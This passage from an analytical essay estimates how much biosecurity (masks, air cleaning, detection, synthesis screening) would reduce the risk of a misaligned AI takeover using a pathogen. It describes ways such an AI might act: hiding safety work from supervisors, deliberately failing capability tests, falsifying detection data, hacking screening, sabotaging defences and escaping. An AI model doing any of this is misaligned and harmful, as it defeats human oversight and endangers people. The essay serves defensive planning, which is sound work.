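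Larsen's split gives some support to an r near 0.5 for the early AIs. A pathogen gets one third and its four alternatives share the other two thirds, so they average one sixth each, or half as much as the pathogen. But an AI would switch to its best alternative, not an average one, so r could well be higher.

The objection that politics would be easier than a pathogen lowers the estimate mainly by lowering F. If politics usually works better, most AIs would choose it from the start, and F would be small. The few that still chose a pathogen would mostly be AIs that nobody in power trusted. Politics would be a poor fallback for them, so the objection does not imply a high r.

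An AI that finds the pathogen route closed might also wait until it is stronger. How much biosecurity reduces the risk then depends on what people do with the delay. Suppose they have a 5% chance each month of discovering the misalignment and dealing with it. A three-month delay removes about 14% of the risk from that AI, and a one-year delay removes about 46%. Biosecurity removes little risk if the next route opens only a few weeks after the pathogen route would have.

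Larsen prefers to describe this difference by how far apart two milestones are, rather than as fast or slow takeoff. He thinks the definitions of those terms are arbitrary and that people attach unstated assumptions to them, such as that the world is paying attention during a slow takeoff. For biosecurity, the useful milestones are the capability at which an AI could take control with a pathogen and the capability at which it could do so by the next-best route.

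Real defences would also fall short of the perfect ones Larsen imagines. With r at 0.5, defences with a 50% chance of stopping an attack would remove about 2 of his 8 points. They would remove more if the risk of failure deterred the AI from attacking.

### If AIs can align their successors

Another commenter thinks far fewer AIs would be stuck with the successor problem than Larsen assumes, because a misaligned AI could solve it by devoting a larger share of its effort to safety than its developers did. Suppose aligning an AI requires a ratio R of safety work to capabilities work. Nobody knows R, so the commenter assumes it is between 1:100 and 10:1, with each tenfold range equally likely. The company devotes 3% of its effort to safety, a ratio of 3:97. Its AI is misaligned, so R must be higher than that. The AI can devote up to half its effort to safety, a ratio of 1:1, so it succeeds if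 R is no higher than 1.

On a logarithmic scale to base 10, R runs from −2 to 1. The company's ratio is at about −1.51 and the AI's is at 0. The chance that the AI succeeds where the company failed is therefore

(0 + 1.51) / (1 + 1.51) ≈ 0.602

This matches the commenter's 60.2%. The arithmetic is right, but the answer moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Assumption changed | Chance that the AI can align its successor |
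|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Company spends 10% on safety | 49% |
| R could be as high as 100:1 | 43% |
| AI can spend only 10% without anyone noticing | 22% |

The last row is the most relevant to an AI that has to hide its work, which Larsen expects to be the case while people still supervise closely. An AI that can work openly, as part of its job, is closer to the first row. The commenter also left out any skill advantage AIs have, and including it would raise every figure.

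The commenter concludes that Larsen's 8% might fall to 2 or 3%. Multiplying 8% by the remaining 39.8% gives 3.2%, so that range is slightly low even if the commenter's assumptions are right. The commenter also double counts some of the reduction, because Larsen had already assumed that 40% of misaligned AIs align their successors or reach a compromise with them. If the 60.2% replaces that 40%, the share of AIs without a solution falls from 60% to about 40%, and the 8% falls to about 5.3%. If it replaces only the 20% that align their successors, and a quarter of the rest still reach a compromise, the share falls to about 30% and the 8% to about 4%.

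Successor alignment is an important uncertainty, but it probably reduces the figure by less than the commenter thinks. If the takeover risk passing through the pathogen route is 4 to 5.3%, and the fallback is half as likely to work, biosecurity would remove 2 to 2.7%.

### Cotra's comparison

In an EA Forum post on where people should work, Ajeya Cotra puts existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30% and from biology at about 1 to 3%. She nonetheless bets that a number of generalists in AI safety and policy (people who are good at operations, research, writing and getting things done) should move to biosecurity. Her reasons are that far fewer people work on biological risk and that much of the work is straightforward, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces.

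She says biology is not her field and that she largely takes the 1 to 3% figure from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie. When a reader asked what it covered, she guessed that it includes accidents and people using AI to make worse weapons, but not misaligned AIs using such weapons to take over. She thinks this biases her comparison somewhat towards AI work, because defences would help against those AIs too. She doesn't think the bias is huge, since disease is only one route to takeover.

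Larsen's proportion allows a rough check. The middle of each range is 25% for AI and 2% for biology, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. If 11% of the AI risk passes through a pathogen, that is about 2.8 points. If the AI's fallback without a pathogen is half as likely to succeed, biosecurity could remove 1.4 of those points. Adding them to the 2% from biology gives 3.4%, which lowers the ratio to about 7 to 1. AI remains the larger problem, as Cotra expected.

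The same reader objected that comparing percentages of doom ignores the value of steering advanced AI towards a better future. Cotra accepted this as a strong reason to work on AI for people who find it persuasive and are suited to the work. But she said that most generalists in the field work on takeover and ordinary misuse, which she thinks can be compared fairly directly with biological risk.

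The forum post *AIxBio looks pretty bad* gives similar advice about the next three to five undecided generalists, because AI work is shorter of specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy. It attributes the shortage of people in biosecurity partly to secrecy, since experts fear that recruiting widely would spread dangerous information, and this leaves few ways into the work. A sceptic commenting on Cotra's post complained that hardly anyone will say what they are worried about, and that the worries they do describe are not very plausible. Secrecy may be justified, but it means outsiders have to take a figure like 1 to 3% largely on trust.

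### Snyder-Beattie and the case for physical barriers

Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In August 2025 he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1 to 3%. He does not think AI is more than ten times as important as biology. For the comparison he supposed a 30% risk from AI, which is ten times the biological risk at the top of his range but thirty times at the bottom, so his claim holds only at the top.

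Wiblin had expected him to argue that the two risks are connected, and he agreed that they are. For example, they discussed how an AI might threaten people with a biological weapon to get its way. But he worked on biology mainly because few people did and the problem looked solvable.

He gives takeover a larger place in his essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*. He now thinks that disease is unlikely to kill everyone directly, and that most existential risk from biology probably comes by indirect paths. These include a collapse from which people could not rebuild industry, but the paths he finds hardest to rule out involve AI takeover, several competing AIs, or AIs that bargain and make threats. This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's guess that his 1 to 3% leaves out takeover. If the figure already includes some takeover risk, adding Larsen's share counts that part twice,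 and the 7 to 1 ratio is too favourable to biology.

Snyder-Beattie also thinks that listing the dangerous families of germs and developing a drug or vaccine for each is doomed to fail against a deliberate attacker, who can choose something not on the list. American biodefence spending shows how narrow the usual approach can be. It rose more than fivefold after the 2001 anthrax attacks, but a congressional investigation in 2021 found that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one anthrax vaccine.

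Many diseases are possible, but they have only a few ways into a human body, so Snyder-Beattie wants to block those. He attributes more than 95% of the risk to attacks on human bodies, less than 5% to attacks on farming and less than 1% to attacks on the environment. Most of the danger to people comes through the air, because water, food and surfaces are easier to make safe.

The plan he described to Wiblin has four parts:

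- **Masks.** Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last 20 years in storage. He thinks they could cost $5 to $10 each.
- **Safer buildings.** Filters clean the air, and a vapour already used in fog machines kills germs in it.
- **Early detection.** Laboratories sequence all the genetic material in samples such as waste water, so they don't have to know in advance what they are looking for.
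- **Drugs and vaccines.** These end the emergency, but he expects them to arrive too late to be the first defence.

A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents per person per year. Thirty million masks, for workers who could not stay at home, would cost $300 million, or $150 million at $5 each, which is within reach of private donors. Snyder-Beattie says that covering every American would cost a hundredth of what the country spends on missile defence, which is about $10 billion a year. Spread over 20 years, 340 million masks would cost $85 million a year at $5 each, just under a hundredth of that spending, or $170 million at $10 each, nearly two hundredths.

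The masks cut the number of germs the wearer breathes in by a factor of 100, and by 10,000 when both people in a conversation wear one. People have to take them off sometimes, though. If 5% of a person's exposure happens without the mask, the total falls by a factor of only about 17:

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 17

Safer buildings matter because they cover the time when people are not wearing masks.

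Snyder-Beattie used to think that protection on this scale would have to wait for advanced AI. In 2020 Shulman had suggested to him that the wealth from such AI could pay for whole cities as well protected as the most secure laboratories. After further calculations, Snyder-Beattie now thinks that existing equipment could protect a household even in the worst cases, and that today's philanthropic budgets might be enough to protect tens of millions of people. This matters for takeover because defences built only after an AI-driven boom would come too late to stop an early attack, and the AIs that build them may be the ones people need protection from.

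### What the institutes are preparing for

Most proposals from research institutes in 2026 concern people who misuse AI. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed on the value of layered defences, including safeguards on AI models, control over who can use them and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They also warned that it is hard to measure how much AI helps in biology.

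Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes a RAND report from August 2026 that sets out nine measures aimed at people who could use AI to design and release a weapon. The measures would restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the lead author, suggests graded access, so that only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to abuse. The report also treats preparedness as deterrence. That idea could extend to an AI, as Buterin's argument about partial defences does.

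In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio proposes standard tests, independent testing before governments buy or deploy a model, and a rule that companies do not give unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default. It warns that nobody has a clear threshold for when a model's biological ability becomes dangerous, because causing harm requires physical work as well as knowledge.

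Forecasts also focus on epidemics caused by people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. The question did not cover attacks by an AI itself.

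Someone who wants to know whether biosecurity protects against takeover therefore has to sort the measures again, with a different attacker in mind.

### Which measures work against an AI acting for itself

| Measure | Against a person using AI | Against an AI acting for itself | How an AI might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Useful, though people find ways round them | Hardly any use | It simply does not refuse |
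| Limits on access to models and data | Useful | Little use | Theft, false identities |
| Synthesis screening | Useful | Some use | Hacking, deceiving staff |
| Early detection | Useful | Useful | Falsifying results |
| Stockpiled masks | Useful | Useful | Disrupting delivery |
| Air cleaning | Useful | Useful | Switching off networked equipment |
| New drugs and vaccines | Useful but slow | Uncertain | Withholding or spoiling designs |

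Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but an AI that pursues its own plan acts without a request. If its goals have gone wrong, its refusals to users are no guide to what it would do unsupervised. A separate filter that blocks dangerous output is somewhat better because it does not depend on the model having good goals, but it works only while the AI remains on its company's servers and cannot tamper with the filter. Refusals by other companies' models might also deny an escaped AI some help.

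Capability tests like SecureBio's are more useful here than refusals because they could show when an AI has become able to attempt a takeover using a pathogen. But a misaligned AI would have reason to do badly on them on purpose.

In synthesis screening, companies that make genetic material to order check what customers ask for and who they are. These checks also apply to an AI's human helpers, so the AI's plan would have to get past a physical supplier. But an AI that is very good at hacking and fraud would be harder to catch than a lone terrorist, so screening is less effective against more capable AIs.

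Masks and clean air protect people after a pathogen is released, whoever released it. They also hinder most of the ways an AI uses a pathogen in takeover stories. The threat of an attack is less frightening to a country whose workers have masks in storage. In Clymer's story, the disease reduces humanity to U3's level of physical power, which would be harder if power stations, ports and armies kept running. In the Sable story, the world hands over its chips because it needs the AI's treatments, and fewer people would need them if fewer caught the disease. Masks would not protect survivors from an AI that has already won and can hunt them with drones.

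The risk of sabotage is the main reason to buy the simplest equipment first. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Demski pointed out that if one defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs expected to invent it could deliberately fail to do so. The objection applies strongly to a vaccine designed by AI during an emergency, but much less to masks made in 2026 and already stored in a local warehouse. Air filters with an ordinary switch are similarly safe, but ventilation run through a networked control system is not.

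Waste water can provide reliable physical evidence for early detection, but sequencing machines turn that evidence into computer files, and an AI could alter the files or the software that interprets them. Laboratories could reduce this risk by keeping physical samples, repeating some of the tests at independent sites, and using older software that no advanced AI has written. These precautions cost little compared with the rest of the system, but people who plan only for misuse may leave them out because they are probably not needed against human attackers.

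The priorities for takeover are therefore masks for essential workers, air cleaning, detection that does not rely on a single AI, screening, and finally refusals and access limits. For misuse, refusals and access limits might sensibly come first, because they stop many would-be attackers cheaply. In a second interview with Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange ranked three approaches by robustness, in an order close to the one for takeover. He considers access controls useful but insufficient, and guardrails on models better than ever but probably not robust in the long term. He is most hopeful about speeding up defensive technology. Against an AI attacker, the defensive technology worth speeding up is the kind people can finish and install before they have to trust AIs to run it.

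### When closing one route is pointless

Many people think biosecurity measures such as masks are a waste of limited time and money as a defence against AI takeover, because they expect the AI to attack in some other way.

They are right about a vastly superhuman AI. If it has many routes and is free to act, r is close to 1 and biosecurity removes almost none of the takeover risk. The people who organise biodefence training similarly concede that a misaligned superintelligence could make their work irrelevant. They justify the work by the danger of an earlier period, which they expect within the next 3 to 15 years, when people or AIs could do enormous damage and nobody could yet prevent it.

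A near-human AI that expects its company to replace it and has no one in power on its side might have no route to takeover worth trying except a pathogen. In that case, closing the pathogen route would remove most of the risk it poses. That risk may be low to begin with, because the AI would also have to survive the collapse the pathogen caused.

Biosecurity should do the most good between those two levels, when an AI can carry out the whole pathogen plan but cannot yet rely on any other plan. The length of that period is unknown. If AI goes from the TED level to vastly superhuman in a few months, the period may barely exist, and defences people start building when it begins will not be ready in time.

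How much takeover risk biosecurity could remove depends on an AI's patience as well as its capability. A near-human AI that can align its successors, or that expects people to hand it power, has no need to attack early, so closing the pathogen route does not change its plans. Larsen puts about three quarters of the risk outside early takeovers. Someone who expects almost all misaligned AIs to be patient should side with the critics however capable the AIs are.

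The critics' best alternative is to spend the money on keeping AIs from becoming misaligned or escaping, since that would block every route to takeover at once. On Larsen's figures, halving the total risk of takeover would remove 35 percentage points, while perfect biosecurity would remove about 4 if the AI's fallback is half as good as a pathogen. Biosecurity is therefore the better way to spend money on preventing takeover only if it costs no more than about a ninth as much as halving the total risk. The cost of thirty million masks can be estimated, but nobody can yet say what halving the risk would cost.
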